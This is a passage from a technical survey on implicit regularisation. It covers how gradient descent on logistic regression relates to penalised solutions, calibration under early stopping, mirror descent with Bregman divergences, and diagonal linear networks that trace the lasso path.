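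The weights partly align with the maximum-margin direction sooner. Bao (2026), in *Non-asymptotic implicit bias of logistic regression at early-stage gradient descent dynamics*, analyses the exponential loss e^(−u) for inputs of length at most one and proves that, early in training, the cosine of the angle between the weights and this direction typically reaches about √γ. The classical guarantee for the perceptron, an early learning rule for linear classifiers, is a cosine of γ. If γ = 0.25, Bao's guarantee allows an angle of up to 60 degrees and the perceptron's up to 76, so even the better one is loose. In Bao's simulations, the direction of the weights settled much faster than their length.

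### Both paths end in the same direction

As λ falls to zero, the penalised solutions for the logistic loss also tend to the maximum-margin direction, a result that Soudry and colleagues credit to Rosset, Zhu and Hastie (2004). Ji, Dudík and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient descent follows the regularization path for general losses*, show that the agreement does not depend on the margin. Their theorem requires three conditions:

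- The loss for each example is convex and strictly decreasing to zero.
- The total training loss has no minimiser.
- The steps are small enough.

If either the training path or the regularisation path converges to a direction, the other converges to the same direction. Late in training, this result is much stronger than the general 45-degree bound.

For separable data and gradient flow, half of the proof is short. Suppose that the regularisation path converges to the direction u. Penalised solutions have the lowest loss for their length, so moving along u is nearly the best way to lower the loss. More precisely, for any α > 0, the point (1 + α)‖θ‖u has no higher loss than θ once θ is long enough. Convexity then implies

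(dθ/dt)ᵀu ≥ (1/(1 + α)) · d‖θ‖/dt

The component of θ along u therefore increases by at least 1/(1 + α) times the increase in the length of θ. As this length goes to infinity, the cosine of the angle between θ and u eventually comes close to or exceeds 1/(1 + α). Since α can be as small as we like, the angle tends to zero.

The other half uses the fact that gradient descent never moves away from a point with a lower loss. Let z be the point with the lowest loss among those of length at most B. Until the weight vector is longer than B, gradient descent cannot move it away from z. If the weight vector settled on one direction while z pointed in a clearly different one, it would have to move away from z before reaching length B, which is impossible.

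The common direction depends on the tail of the loss. With a polynomial tail such as 1/u, the influence of an example falls like 1/u², so an example at distance 1 has 2.25 times as much influence as one at distance 1.5, however long the weights become. A large group of distant examples can therefore pull the boundary close to a few other examples. Ji and colleagues construct data sets of n examples whose maximum margin is a constant, while the direction given by the loss 1/u has a margin of order 1/√n. Both paths share this poor direction, so their agreement is not evidence that the classifier is good.

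For some losses, the direction of the weights never converges. Ji and colleagues construct a loss that alternates between stretches of e^(−u) and 1/u, placed so that the direction of the penalised solutions oscillates forever. By the theorem, the direction of the training path does not converge either.

The theorem also covers data that are only partly separable, if the loss has a positive second derivative. In such data, some examples conflict with one another, and the weights converge to a finite point in the directions that these examples span. At right angles to those directions, the weights grow without limit and separate the remaining examples. The two paths converge to the same finite point, and if the direction of growth converges for either path, it converges to the same direction for the other.

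These results all concern the ends of the paths. Ji and colleagues note that such results justify only fairly late stopping, and they leave open what happens for general losses when training stops much earlier.

### The distance between the weights at late times

Two long vectors can point in nearly the same direction and still be far apart. For logistic regression on separable data, Wu and colleagues prove that the distance between the paths tends to zero if the support vectors with aᵢ > 0 span the same space as all the examples. This condition often holds in high dimensions, where every example may be a support vector. The result also requires a suitable λ for each t. For example, the one-parameter problem satisfies the span condition, but the distance grows without limit if λ = 1/t.

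If the condition fails, the distance can go to infinity under every matching rule. The counterexample has two positive examples, and we can take their inputs to be (1, 0) and (1, 1). The maximum-margin direction is (1, 0). Both examples lie at distance 1 from the boundary, but the second has aᵢ = 0. For the exponential loss, which the logistic loss approaches when the weights are large, dividing the equation for θ₂ by the one for θ₁ gives

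dθ₂/dθ₁ = 1/(1 + e^(θ₂))

This is the one-parameter problem with θ₁ in place of time. The penalised solutions satisfy θ₂(1 + e^(θ₂)) = θ₁, so the gap in θ₂ follows the last column of the table. The gap reaches 1.21 at θ₁ = 100, but θ₁ grows only like log t, so this takes an elapsed time of more than 10⁴³. No training run lasts that long, so the divergence matters only in theory.

Wu and colleagues conjecture that the distance between the paths always tends to either zero or infinity. A small change to their example contradicts this. If we move the second input to (2, 1), the maximum-margin direction is still (1, 0), but the second data point is now further from the boundary, so its influence fades sooner. Under gradient flow from zero, θ₂ rises to about 0.5 and stays there. In the penalised solutions, θ₂ tends to zero because the penalty keeps shrinking it after the data point has lost its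 influence. The distance therefore tends to about 0.5.

### Predicted probabilities

Multiplying the weights by a positive number doesn't change the predicted labels, but it changes the probabilities. Suppose a model has the correct weights and gives some input a 70% probability of belonging to class 1. The table shows what happens as we scale up these weights. The last column is the expected logistic loss on a new example with this input.

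| Length of the weights | Predicted probability of class 1 | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.700 | 0.611 |
| Twice as long | 0.845 | 0.677 |
| Ten times as long | 0.9998 | 2.542 |

When the weight vector is longest, the model still predicts the more likely label, but it assigns almost zero probability to an outcome that occurs 30% of the time.

Wu and colleagues show that training to convergence has this effect whenever the labels are noisy and the model is large enough to separate them. In their setting, the inputs are normally distributed with any covariance matrix of finite total variance, and the labels follow a logistic model with true parameters w. The scores xᵀw have limited variance, so even the true model makes errors. The inputs vary in at least n directions, so the n training examples are almost surely separable.

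As training continues, the predicted probability for almost every input tends to 0 or 1. The less likely label still occurs, and the loss on it grows in proportion to the length of the weight vector. The logistic risk (expected logistic loss on new data) therefore goes to infinity. The calibration error, the average squared difference between the predicted and true probabilities, stays above a positive constant.

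The proof applies to any sequence of weights that grows without limit while its direction converges, even to the true direction. This includes penalised solutions as λ falls to zero on a fixed data set. Either early stopping or a penalty is necessary here because it limits the length of the weights.

With a well-chosen stopping time, the excess logistic risk and the calibration error both tend to zero as n grows. To prove this, Wu and colleagues keep only the k components of w that contribute most to the scores and call the result w_k. They stop when the training loss first falls to that of w_k. With probability at least 1 − δ, the excess logistic risk is then at most a constant times

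√(max(1, V‖w_k‖²) · ln²(n/δ)/n) + R_k

where V is the total variance of the inputs and R_k is the variance of the part of the score that w_k omits. As n grows, k can grow slowly enough for both terms to vanish. This holds for every problem in the setting, even if w has infinitely many components and infinite length. But the stopping rule depends on w, which nobody knows in practice, so the result is a guarantee for the best stopping time and not a method for finding it.

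People often stop training when the loss on validation data begins to rise. Soudry and colleagues warn that this loss can rise while the predicted labels are still improving. If the maximum-margin direction misclassifies even one validation example, the validation loss eventually grows like log t. They trained a convolutional neural network on the CIFAR-10 image data set. Between 50 and 4,000 passes through the data, the validation loss rose from 0.52 to 1.18, while the share of misclassified validation images fell from 12.4% to 8.9%. They therefore recommend monitoring classification errors instead. This is sensible if only the labels matter, but for someone who uses the predicted probabilities, the rising loss means that those probabilities are getting worse.

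One remedy is to correct the probabilities after training. *Rethinking Early Stopping* (2025) splits the validation loss into calibration error and refinement error, the part that remains after the best correction of the probabilities. It proves, for a simple model, that different amounts of regularisation minimise the two errors, so stopping at the lowest validation loss minimises neither. Its method estimates the refinement error by fitting a simple correction to the probabilities at regular points in training, stops where this error is lowest, and keeps the correction. In experiments on several architectures and kinds of data, it gave a lower test loss than stopping at the lowest validation loss.

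### Errors in predicted labels

Correcting the probabilities does not help if the weights point in a poor direction. Wu and colleagues prove that any classifier that fits every training label, including the maximum-margin one, can have this problem. They assume that only k components of the input carry information about the label, that n is well above k log k, and that the inputs vary in about n log n dimensions. The classification error then exceeds the true model's by at least a constant times 1/√(log n).

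The cause is label noise. Wu and colleagues explain that the k informative components cannot separate n examples with noisy labels, so a classifier that fits all the labels must also rely on uninformative components. These components add noise to the score on new inputs.

Stopped gradient descent does much better, because accurate probabilities guarantee accurate labels. If C is the calibration error, then

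excess classification error ≤ 2√C ≤ √(2 × excess logistic risk)

Suppose the variance of the i-th input component falls like i⁻² and w has finite length. The excess logistic risk of stopped gradient descent is then at most of order n^(−2/3), up to logarithmic factors, and the excess classification error is at most of order n^(−1/3). Ignoring constants and logarithms, about 1,000 examples are enough for an excess error of 0.1. A classifier that fits every label needs e¹⁰⁰ examples, or more than 10⁴³, for the same excess error.

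This comparison assumes that the number of parameters grows with the data. If it stays fixed, enough noisy examples will make the data inseparable, so the model can't fit every label.

*Minimax Optimal Early-Stopped Gradient Descent for Gaussian Mixture Classification* (Buna, Liu and Rebeschini, 2026) extends the comparison to data that do not follow the logistic model. Each class is normally distributed around its own centre, and each label is flipped with the same probability p < 0.5. If the variance of the i-th component falls like i^(−2a), for some a > 1/2, the excess classification error of stopped gradient descent is of order n^(−2a/(2a+1)). No method can guarantee a faster rate over all the centres the paper covers.

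They prove a lower bound of order n/d for classifiers that fit every label, when the number of parameters d is much larger than n. When d is close to n log n, the bound is of order 1/log n. Unlike the bound of Wu and colleagues, it does not require the signal to lie in a few components. It weakens as d grows, so it does not rule out good performance by much larger models that fit every label. Earlier work has found cases where such models perform well, which is known as benign overfitting.

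Buna and colleagues stop gradient descent when the weights first become four times as long as the ideal weights. Their proof uses only two facts about the stopped weights: their length is bounded, and their training loss is no higher than that of the best logistic model. The weights with the lowest training loss within the same length limit satisfy both, so they have the same guarantee. These weights are also the penalised solution for some λ. The advantage over fitting every label therefore comes from regularisation in general, not specifically from early stopping.

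For least squares, gradient descent stopped early can have a much smaller error than ridge regression when the signal lies mainly in steep directions. Wu and colleagues' bounds are not precise enough to show whether either method can have a similar advantage over the other in logistic regression.

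## Mirror descent and penalties other than squared length

Each step of gradient descent balances lowering the loss against the squared distance moved, and stopping early resembles a penalty on the squared distance from the starting point. Mirror descent replaces squared distance with another measure of distance, so stopping it early resembles a different penalty. When there are many parameters and the signal is sparse, choosing a suitable measure can reduce the prediction error by a large factor.

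### The mirror descent update

The gradient descent step from θₖ leads to the point that minimises

∇f(θₖ)ᵀθ + (1/2η) ‖θ − θₖ‖²

The first term is a linear approximation of the loss, and the second keeps the step short. Mirror descent replaces half the squared distance with a Bregman divergence. To construct one, we choose a strictly convex function φ, the potential, and measure the gap at u between φ and its tangent plane at v:

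D(u, v) = φ(u) − φ(v) − ∇φ(v)ᵀ(u − v)

The gap is zero if u = v and positive otherwise. Unlike a distance, it can change when u and v swap places. Setting the gradient of the new objective to zero gives the update

∇φ(θₖ₊₁) = ∇φ(θₖ) − η∇f(θₖ)

Mirror descent therefore applies the gradient step to ∇φ(θ) instead of θ. When φ(θ) = ½‖θ‖², the gradient ∇φ(θ) is θ itself and D is half the squared distance, so the method is ordinary gradient descent.

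The other standard case is positive weights that sum to one, such as the weights for averaging the predictions of d models. The potential is Σ θᵢ log θᵢ, and its divergence is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence Σ uᵢ log(uᵢ/vᵢ). The resulting method, exponentiated gradient, multiplies each weight by exp(−η ∂f/∂θᵢ) and then divides all the weights by their sum. A weight can shrink towards zero but never reaches it in finite time.

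### The inequality for Bregman divergences

The inequality that Paik and colleagues prove for gradient descent has a direct counterpart:

f(θ_T) − f(z) ≤ (D(z, θ₀) − D(z, θ_T))/t

It holds for every comparison point z and every convex, smooth loss. The main change in the proof is in the first step, which expanded the squared distance to z. An identity for Bregman divergences now takes its place:

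D(z, θₖ) − D(z, θₖ₊₁) = η∇f(θₖ)ᵀ(θₖ₊₁ − z) + D(θₖ₊₁, θₖ)

The second step again uses convexity and smoothness. Smoothness leaves an error of up to (L/2)‖θₖ₊₁ − θₖ‖², which the last term of the identity must offset. It does if D(u, v) is at least (α/2)‖u − v‖² for some α > 0 and the step size is at most α/L. The final step is to add up the inequalities, as before.

We can measure α and L in any norm. In the norm ‖·‖₁, exponentiated gradient has α = 1, and least squares with inputs of ±1 has L = 1 for any number of parameters d. In the Euclidean norm, L can be as large as d for the same problem.

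The penalised problem to compare with is

minimise f(θ) + λD(θ, θ₀)

With λ = 1/t, the solution θ_λ satisfies the same inequality by a margin of at least D(θ_λ, θ₀)/t. It also satisfies ∇φ(θ_λ) = ∇φ(θ₀) − t∇f(θ_λ), so, like the ridge solution, it is reached from θ₀ in a single step of size t that uses the gradient at the endpoint.

The inequality also limits the size of the stopped solution. Suppose that training starts at zero and φ = h², where h is a norm whose square is differentiable. Convexity of h implies

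D(z, θ) ≥ (h(z) − h(θ))²

If z has the same training loss as θ_T, then D(z, θ_T) is at most D(z, 0) = h(z)², so h(θ_T) ≤ 2h(z). The stopped solution is therefore at most twice as large, in the norm h, as the smallest solution with the same training loss. In *Self-Regularized Learning Methods*, Schölpple, Liu and Steinwart (2026) call a method self-regularised if it has such a guarantee, possibly with a constant other than 2, and can reach every training loss between its starting value and the minimum. They prove that a large class of mirror descent methods has this property, and they derive bounds on the prediction error using only this property and assumptions about the learning problem.

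Some useful losses are not smooth in any norm. For example, the loss for a model of counts with expected values Xθ, where the inputs and parameters are positive, contains −log(xᵢᵀθ), which becomes infinitely steep as the expected count approaches zero. Paik and colleagues show that the inequality still holds if Lφ − f is convex and the step size is at most 1/L. For the count model, the potential −Σ log θᵢ meets this condition. Stopping early then resembles adding the penalty Σ (θᵢ/θ₀ᵢ − log(θᵢ/θ₀ᵢ) − 1), which is infinite when any parameter is zero.

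### An exact match for linear losses

If the loss is linear, its gradient is the same everywhere, so one long step reaches the same point as many short ones. Mirror descent stopped at time t therefore gives the same solution as the penalised problem with λ = 1/t.

Linear losses arise when a system picks one of d models at random, with probabilities θ, and uses its prediction. If model j has average training loss Rⱼ, the expected loss is Σ θⱼRⱼ. Paik and colleagues show that exponentiated gradient from starting weights u gives, after time t,

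θⱼ proportional to uⱼ exp(−tRⱼ)

This distribution also exactly minimises the expected loss plus λ times the KL divergence from u, with λ = 1/t. Statisticians call it the Gibbs posterior. If Rⱼ is the average negative log-likelihood over n examples, stopping at t = n gives the ordinary Bayesian posterior with prior u.

Suppose two models have losses of 0.2 and 0.5, and each starts with weight 0.5. At λ = 0.1, or t = 10, the weights are proportional to e⁻² and e⁻⁵, which gives about 0.95 and 0.05. A hundred steps of size 0.1 and a single step of size 10 both produce exactly these weights. Gradient descent restricted to weights that sum to one would shift weight to the first model at a constant rate, and the second model's weight would reach zero at about t = 3.3.

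For curved losses the match is only approximate, and it can be looser than for gradient descent. An example is the loss ½(θ − 1)² with one positive parameter θ, the potential θ log θ − θ, and a starting value of 0.01. In the limit of small steps, log θ grows at the rate 1 − θ, so θ follows an S-shaped curve over time.

| Elapsed time t | Mirror descent | Penalised, λ = 1/t |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.027 | 0.026 |
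| 5 | 0.600 | 0.312 |
| 10 | 0.996 | 0.592 |

The gap exceeds 0.4 at t = 10, while the corresponding gap for gradient descent in least squares never exceeds about 0.20. The two solutions are closer on the logarithmic scale, where the algorithm takes its steps. At t = 5, log θ has risen by 4.1 for mirror descent and by 3.4 for the penalised solution.

### Many parameters

The envelope for the penalised loss of a stopped run also has a counterpart, but it can be much wider. The proof for gradient descent used the triangle inequality, which Bregman divergences do not satisfy. Paik and colleagues therefore replace the divergences with multiples of a squared norm, using

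(α/2)‖u − v‖² ≤ D(u, v) and D(z, θ₀) ≤ (G/2)‖z − θ₀‖²

The penalty strengths at the two ends of the envelope then differ by a factor of 2G/α + 2, compared with four for gradient descent. For exponentiated gradient from equal weights, α = 1 and G = d in the norm ‖·‖₁, so the factor is 2d + 2, which is 2,002 for d = 1,000 models.

The dimension appears because no multiple of the squared norm closely approximates the KL divergence. For a small change of total size r from equal weights, the divergence is about r²/2 if the change is spread evenly over all the weights, but about dr²/4 if it moves weight from one model to another.

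For large changes the divergence grows much more slowly, since it reaches only log d when all the weight moves to one model. Paik and colleagues use this to derive a second envelope, with a penalty on ‖θ − θ₀‖₁ instead of its square. The factor is now of order log d, provided the stopped weights have moved at least some fixed distance from equal weights. If that distance is 1, the factor for 1,000 models is about 18.

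In their experiments, even this was pessimistic. They combined 20 models using 200 examples, and 60 models using 30 examples, in linear, logistic and Poisson regression. The penalised training loss of exponentiated gradient stayed close to the lower limit of the envelope. The prediction errors of the stopped and KL-penalised solutions formed similar curves, and λ = 1/t was the best of the matching rules plotted. For gradient descent, the weaker penalty λ = 1/(2t) had matched better. The lowest errors along the two paths were close, and neither was consistently lower. The individual weights also followed similar paths. But the experiments used at most 60 models and independent inputs, so they provide little evidence about how the match changes in high dimensions.

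A KL penalty may also explain a finding about mixture models, in which each observation comes from one of several sources with unknown weights. *Transformers Learn Latent Mixture Models In-Context via Mirror Descent* (2026) reports that a few steps of mirror descent bring the estimated weights close to the Bayesian mean, while training to convergence gives the less accurate maximum-likelihood estimate. The paper proposes, but does not prove, that the stopped run follows the path of an entropy penalty. As evidence, it shows that a well-chosen penalty of this kind performs about as well as the Bayesian estimate.

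The prediction error of exponentiated gradient depends only weakly on the number of models. Suppose that each model's predictions have an average square of at most 1 and that the noise has light tails with scale σ. Paik and colleagues compare the stopped weights with the best weights whose KL divergence from the start is at most b. At a suitable stopping time, the excess risk is at most

2σ √(b(log(2d) + δ)/n)

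with probability at least 1 − e^(−δ). From equal weights, b = log d is enough to include every possible weighting. For logistic regression with 10,000 examples, the bound at 95% probability is about 0.09 for 1,000 models and 0.13 for 100,000. Their bound for gradient descent is of order √(d/n) and rises from at least 0.16 to at least 1.6 when the average square of every model's predictions is exactly 1. The bound for the KL-penalised solution is twice the one for stopping early, but this is again a difference between proofs and not evidence that stopping is better.

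### The solution at the end of training

When many parameter vectors fit the data perfectly, the potential determines which of them mirror descent reaches. For least squares, the earlier argument about the rows of X applies to ∇φ(θ) instead of θ. So if the run converges to a solution θ*, then ∇φ(θ*) − ∇φ(θ₀) is a weighted sum of those rows. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that this is exactly the condition for θ* to have the smallest D(θ, θ₀) among all solutions. Gunasekar and colleagues showed in 2018 that the result extends to any loss that depends on θ only through Xθ.

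The earlier example had a single data point with inputs (1, 2) and outcome 5. The table compares gradient descent with mirror descent for positive parameters, using the potential Σ (θᵢ log θᵢ − θᵢ).

| Starting point | Gradient descent ends at | Mirror descent ends at |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (1.40, 1.80) | (1.35, 1.82) |
| (0.01, 0.01) | (1.00, 2.00) | (0.16, 2.42) |
| (0.0001, 0.0001) | (1.00, 2.00) | (0.02, 2.49) |

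As the starting point shrinks to zero, gradient descent approaches the shortest solution, (1, 2). Mirror descent approaches (0, 2.5), the solution with the smallest sum of absolute values. The lasso path also ends there. From a tiny starting value c, the divergence is roughly log(1/c) times the sum of the parameters, so minimising one nearly minimises the other. With mirror descent, the starting point affects the kind of solution as well as its position.

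### Sparse regression with hyperbolic entropy

Regression coefficients can be negative, so exponentiated gradient does not apply to them directly. Vaškevičius, Kanade and Rebeschini (2020), in *The Statistical Complexity of Early-Stopped Mirror Descent*, use a potential that allows both signs, the hyperbolic entropy:

φ(θ) = Σ [θᵢ arcsinh(θᵢ/γ) − √(θᵢ² + γ²)]

where γ is a small positive number. In the limit of small steps, each coefficient follows

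dθᵢ/dt = −√(θᵢ² + γ²) · ∂f/∂θᵢ

Larger coefficients move faster, so a few can grow while the rest stay close to zero. Gradient descent on certain simple networks follows nearly the same equation.

The divergence from zero behaves much like the lasso penalty. With γ = 0.0001, a single coefficient of 1 has a divergence of about 8.9, and ten coefficients of 0.1 total about 6.6. The sum of absolute values is 1 in both cases, while the sum of squares falls from 1 to 0.1. Hyperbolic entropy therefore only mildly favours spreading the signal over many coefficients, whereas squared length strongly favours it.

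Vaškevičius and colleagues tested the method on simulated data with 200 examples and 100 independent inputs. Ten of the true coefficients were 1 or −1, the rest were zero, and the noise had standard deviation 5. Averaged over 100 runs, the lowest excess risk along the path was nearly ten times smaller for hyperbolic entropy than for gradient descent. The lasso had a similar kind of advantage over ridge regression. Sparse signals suit both the lasso and hyperbolic entropy, so the experiment does not show that either is better in general.

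Their theory replaces the convexity inequality with an identity that holds for least squares:

∇f(θ)ᵀ(θ − z) = f(θ) − f(z) + (1/2n)‖X(θ − z)‖²

In the limit of small steps, the left-hand side is the rate at which D(z, θ) falls. As long as the right-hand side is positive, θ gets closer to z. The divergence cannot fall below zero, so the right-hand side must drop to any chosen level a > 0 within time D(z, θ₀)/a. Until then, θ is never further from z than at the start.

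Now let z be the true coefficients w, with y = Xw + ε. When the right-hand side reaches a, the error in predicting the noise-free outcomes satisfies

‖X(θ − w)‖²/n ≤ εᵀX(θ − w)/n + a

The noise term is at most ‖θ − w‖₁ times the largest entry of Xᵀε/n in absolute value, which is of order σ√(log d/n). A limit on ‖θ‖₁ is therefore enough to control the error. For hyperbolic entropy with small γ, Vaškevičius and colleagues show that ‖θ‖₁ stays below 6‖w‖₁ log(3/γ) until the stopping time. The prediction error is then at most of order

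σ‖w‖₁ √(log d/n) · log(3/γ)

Earlier analyses of nearly the same algorithm required the inputs to be almost uncorrelated. This analysis only requires a limit on the size of each input, but the constants in its error bound are large. On the simulated data, the bound is above 2,000, while predicting zero for every example gives an error of about 10. The bound supports the rate at which the error falls but does not explain the result of the experiment.

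The same argument shows that, for any limit on D(θ, θ₀), some stopping time has nearly the same bound on excess risk as minimising the training loss within that limit. This requires bounded data but not a strongly convex loss. Suggala and colleagues did require strong convexity for their bound on the distance between the two paths. Qian and Qian note that this bound also extends to mirror descent.

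### Sharper bounds

The factor log(3/γ) comes from the potential. *Sharp Risk Bounds for Early-Stopping in Gaussian Linear Regression* (Wegel, Kur and Rebeschini, 2026) removes it by using potentials whose square root h is convex. These potentials satisfy D(z, θ) ≥ (h(z) − h(θ))², which keeps the stopped solution within a constant multiple of the size of w.

One such potential is ‖θ‖ₚ², where ‖θ‖ₚ = (Σ|θᵢ|^p)^(1/p) and p = 1 + 1/log d. This norm is differentiable away from zero but differs from ‖θ‖₁ by less than a factor of e, so when a run is stopped, ‖θ‖₁ is less than 2e ≈ 5.4 times the smallest value possible at the same training loss. A squared and rescaled version of hyperbolic entropy also works.

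Wegel and colleagues assume normal noise with variance 1 and true coefficients in a known convex set, such as those with ‖w‖₁ ≤ τ. Their bound depends on how far noise can pull the predictions within an enlarged copy of this set. For a radius r, consider all changes in the predictions of length at most r that the enlarged set allows, and take the expected value of their largest inner product with the noise. The critical value r₀ is the smallest radius at which this expectation is no more than r²/2. With high probability, the prediction error at the best stopping time is at most

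2r₀²/n + a small remainder

Earlier work had used the same kind of radius to bound the error of least squares restricted to the set, which for ‖θ‖₁ ≤ τ is a form of the lasso. If no input has an average square above 1 and d ≥ τ√n, both methods have an error of at most order

τ √(log(ed/(τ√n))/n)

or the number of independent inputs divided by n, if that is smaller. No method can guarantee a better rate for all such data. The earlier bound for hyperbolic entropy was larger by a factor of at least order log d.

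These rates hold even if the training path departs from the lasso path. Wegel and colleagues plot the paths for several potentials in a two-parameter example, and some visibly differ from the lasso path. The proof needs only a limit on the size of the stopped solution and the inequality this solution satisfies at the stopping time. More generally, Vaškevičius and colleagues point out that there may be no practical constrained problem with the same solutions as stopped mirror descent, because their argument confines the solution to a region around the unknown z that may not be convex.

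For other convex sets, Wegel and colleagues prove that a suitable potential always exists. Under some regularity conditions, the largest error of stopped mirror descent over the set is at most a constant times that of constrained least squares. The constant is at least 84, though they did not try to make it small. In simulations with six randomly generated sets in ten dimensions, the best errors of mirror descent and constrained least squares were similar, and mirror descent with a potential fitted to the set did better than gradient descent.

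Stopped mirror descent can also beat constrained least squares. The best stopped solution had a lower error in one simulation, where the constraint was ‖θ‖ₚ ≤ 1 with p = 3/2 and the true vector had a single nonzero entry. The theory cannot explain the difference, because the same radius bounds both errors.

All of these guarantees are for the best stopping time, which can depend on the noise and the true coefficients. *On convergence rates of stochastic mirror descent method under the discrepancy principle* (2026) analyses a practical rule for systems of equations with noisy data, which stops the algorithm when the remaining error in the equations is comparable to the noise level. The algorithm updates on one part of the system at a time and uses a verification set for the stopping rule, which avoids regular checks of the whole system. The convergence rates hold on average for the solution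 the algorithm returns, but the user has to know the noise level in advance.

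## Diagonal linear networks and the lasso path

Ordinary gradient descent can behave like mirror descent, and so have a similar effect to the same penalties, if we parameterise the model differently. When each regression coefficient is a product of two trained weights, the predictions are still linear in the inputs, but early stopping can resemble the lasso instead of ridge regression.

### Coefficients as products of weights

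A diagonal linear network sets θᵢ = uᵢvᵢ and trains the 2d weights u and v. It is a two-layer neural network in which each input has its own hidden unit and the units apply no nonlinear function. The loss is still f(θ), but gradient flow now acts on the weights:

duᵢ/dt = −vᵢ ∂f/∂θᵢ and dvᵢ/dt = −uᵢ ∂f/∂θᵢ

By the product rule, θᵢ changes at the rate −(uᵢ² + vᵢ²) ∂f/∂θᵢ. The squares uᵢ² and vᵢ² always change at the same rate, so their difference stays constant. Suppose that every uᵢ starts at α > 0 and every vᵢ at zero. Then uᵢ² − vᵢ² = α² throughout training, and

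dθᵢ/dt = −√(4θᵢ² + α⁴) · ∂f/∂θᵢ

In the limit of small steps, this is mirror descent with hyperbolic entropy and γ = α²/2, run at twice the speed. The loss is convex in the coefficients θ, though not in the weights, so results about mirror descent apply to θ.

If α is large, the square root is close to α² for every coefficient, and θ follows ordinary gradient flow at a different speed. If α is small, larger coefficients move faster. Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020) prove in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models* that, for every α, when training ends at a perfect fit, the solution has the smallest hyperbolic entropy among all perfect fits. In the earlier example with inputs (1, 2) and outcome 5, the run ends at (0.99, 2.00) for α = 4, at (0.66, 2.17) for α = 1 and at (0.08, 2.46) for α = 0.1. As α shrinks, the solution moves from the perfect fit with the smallest Euclidean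 norm towards the one with the smallest sum of absolute values.

### Why a small start favours sparse solutions

Integrating the equation for θᵢ gives

θᵢ(t) = (α²/2) sinh(2Gᵢ(t)), where Gᵢ(t) = −∫₀ᵗ (∂f/∂θᵢ) dt

The function sinh grows exponentially, so a coefficient stays tiny until Gᵢ is close to log(1/α) in size. This suggests measuring both time and the accumulated gradient in units of log(1/α):

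τ = t/log(1/α) and pᵢ = Gᵢ/log(1/α)

Once training is under way, |θᵢ| is about ¼α^(2(1−|pᵢ|)). With α = 0.003, it is less than 0.001 at |pᵢ| = 0.5, about 0.08 at 0.9 and 0.25 at 1. |pᵢ| cannot go much above 1, because |θᵢ| would then become very large and raise the loss.

In the limit of small α, pᵢ therefore stays between −1 and 1. The coefficient is zero while pᵢ is strictly between these values, and it can be positive only when pᵢ = 1 and negative only when pᵢ = −1. The coefficients with the steepest gradients are the first for which pᵢ reaches 1 or −1. Once they fit part of the outcomes, the gradients of the others usually shrink, and many of those coefficients may stay at zero.

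### Jumps between sparse fits

*Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Diagonal Linear Networks* (Pesme and Flammarion, 2023) proves that these conditions determine the whole training path in the limit of small α. The coefficients stay constant until some pᵢ reaches 1 or −1, then jump and stay constant again. Between jumps, the weights are near a saddle point of the loss, where the gradient is zero but the loss is not at a minimum. Each saddle is a least-squares fit that uses only some of the predictors.

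In the earlier example with two predictors of correlation 0.9 and least-squares coefficients (2, 1), the initial gradients are 2.9 and 2.8 in size. The path is as follows:

1. Both coefficients stay at zero until p₁ reaches 1, at τ = 1/2.9 ≈ 0.345.
2. The first coefficient jumps to 2.9, its least-squares value when it is used alone. The remaining gradient for the second predictor is only 0.19, so p₂ takes until τ ≈ 0.526 to rise from 0.966 to 1.
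3. The coefficients jump to (2, 1), where the gradient is zero and training ends.

This procedure resembles least angle regression (LARS), a standard method that computes the lasso path by stepping between the points where the set of active predictors changes. However, LARS can continue from any point on the lasso path, whereas the network's next jump depends, through p, on the whole history of the gradient. After submitting their paper, Pesme and Flammarion learned that their algorithm was already known in signal processing as the adaptive inverse scale space method.

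The theorem assumes only that the inputs are in general position, which random data from a continuous distribution almost surely satisfy. The loss falls at every jump, and the last point is the solution with the smallest ‖θ‖₁ among all best fits. If the predictors are nearly uncorrelated and a few coefficients of clearly different sizes fit the data exactly, these coefficients become nonzero in order from largest to smallest, each at about τ = 1/|θᵢ|. On other data, coefficients can also return to zero.

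### The average of the path and the lasso

The jumps seem to rule out a match with the lasso, whose path is continuous. Berthier (2026), in *Diagonal Linear Networks and the Lasso Regularization Path*, shows that the match appears if we average the coefficients over the run so far:

θ̄(τ) = (1/τ) ∫₀^τ θ(τ′) dτ′

He compares this average with the solution of

minimise f(θ) + λ‖θ‖₁, with λ = 1/τ = log(1/α)/t

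The table shows the limit of small α for the two correlated predictors. The last column gives the average of the path, which here equals the lasso solution.

| Rescaled time τ | Current coefficients | Average so far, and lasso at λ = 1/τ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| 0.4 | (2.90, 0) | (0.40, 0) |
| 0.5 | (2.90, 0) | (0.90, 0) |
| 0.6 | (2, 1) | (1.12, 0.12) |
| 1 | (2, 1) | (1.47, 0.47) |
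| 5 | (2, 1) | (1.89, 0.89) |

The match follows from the conditions on p. In least squares the gradient is linear in θ, so adding it up along the path is the same as evaluating it at the average and multiplying by τ:

p(τ) = −τ∇f(θ̄(τ))

A vector θ solves the lasso at λ = 1/τ exactly when every entry of −τ∇f(θ) lies between −1 and 1 and equals the sign of θᵢ wherever θᵢ is not zero. The average always meets the first condition. It also meets the second if each pᵢ stays at its limit after coefficient i switches on. If coefficient i switches off and pᵢ moves away from the limit, the average stays nonzero for a while and is not a lasso solution during that time.

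Berthier's condition is that, when each lasso solution is multiplied by its τ, none of the resulting coefficients ever moves back towards zero as τ grows. Under this condition, the lasso objective at θ̄(τ) converges to its minimum as α goes to zero, for every fixed τ. If the lasso solution is also unique, θ̄(τ) converges to it, so a single training run gives the entire lasso path.

The theorem covers any convex quadratic loss, with or without noise in the data. It allows more general starting weights, as long as their size shrinks with α and uᵢ and vᵢ differ in absolute value. It also covers training with an explicit penalty (κ/2)(‖u‖² + ‖v‖²) on the weights, in which case the total lasso penalty becomes κ + 1/τ.

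The explicit penalty has this effect because the smallest value of ½(uᵢ² + vᵢ²) with uᵢvᵢ = θᵢ is |θᵢ|, so a ridge penalty on the weights is a lasso penalty on the coefficients. A run stopped at time t matches a lasso penalty of log(1/α)/t, which at α = 0.003 is about 5.8 times the 1/t given by the usual rule. The general results for convex losses do not apply here because the loss is not convex in the weights.

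### When coefficients switch off

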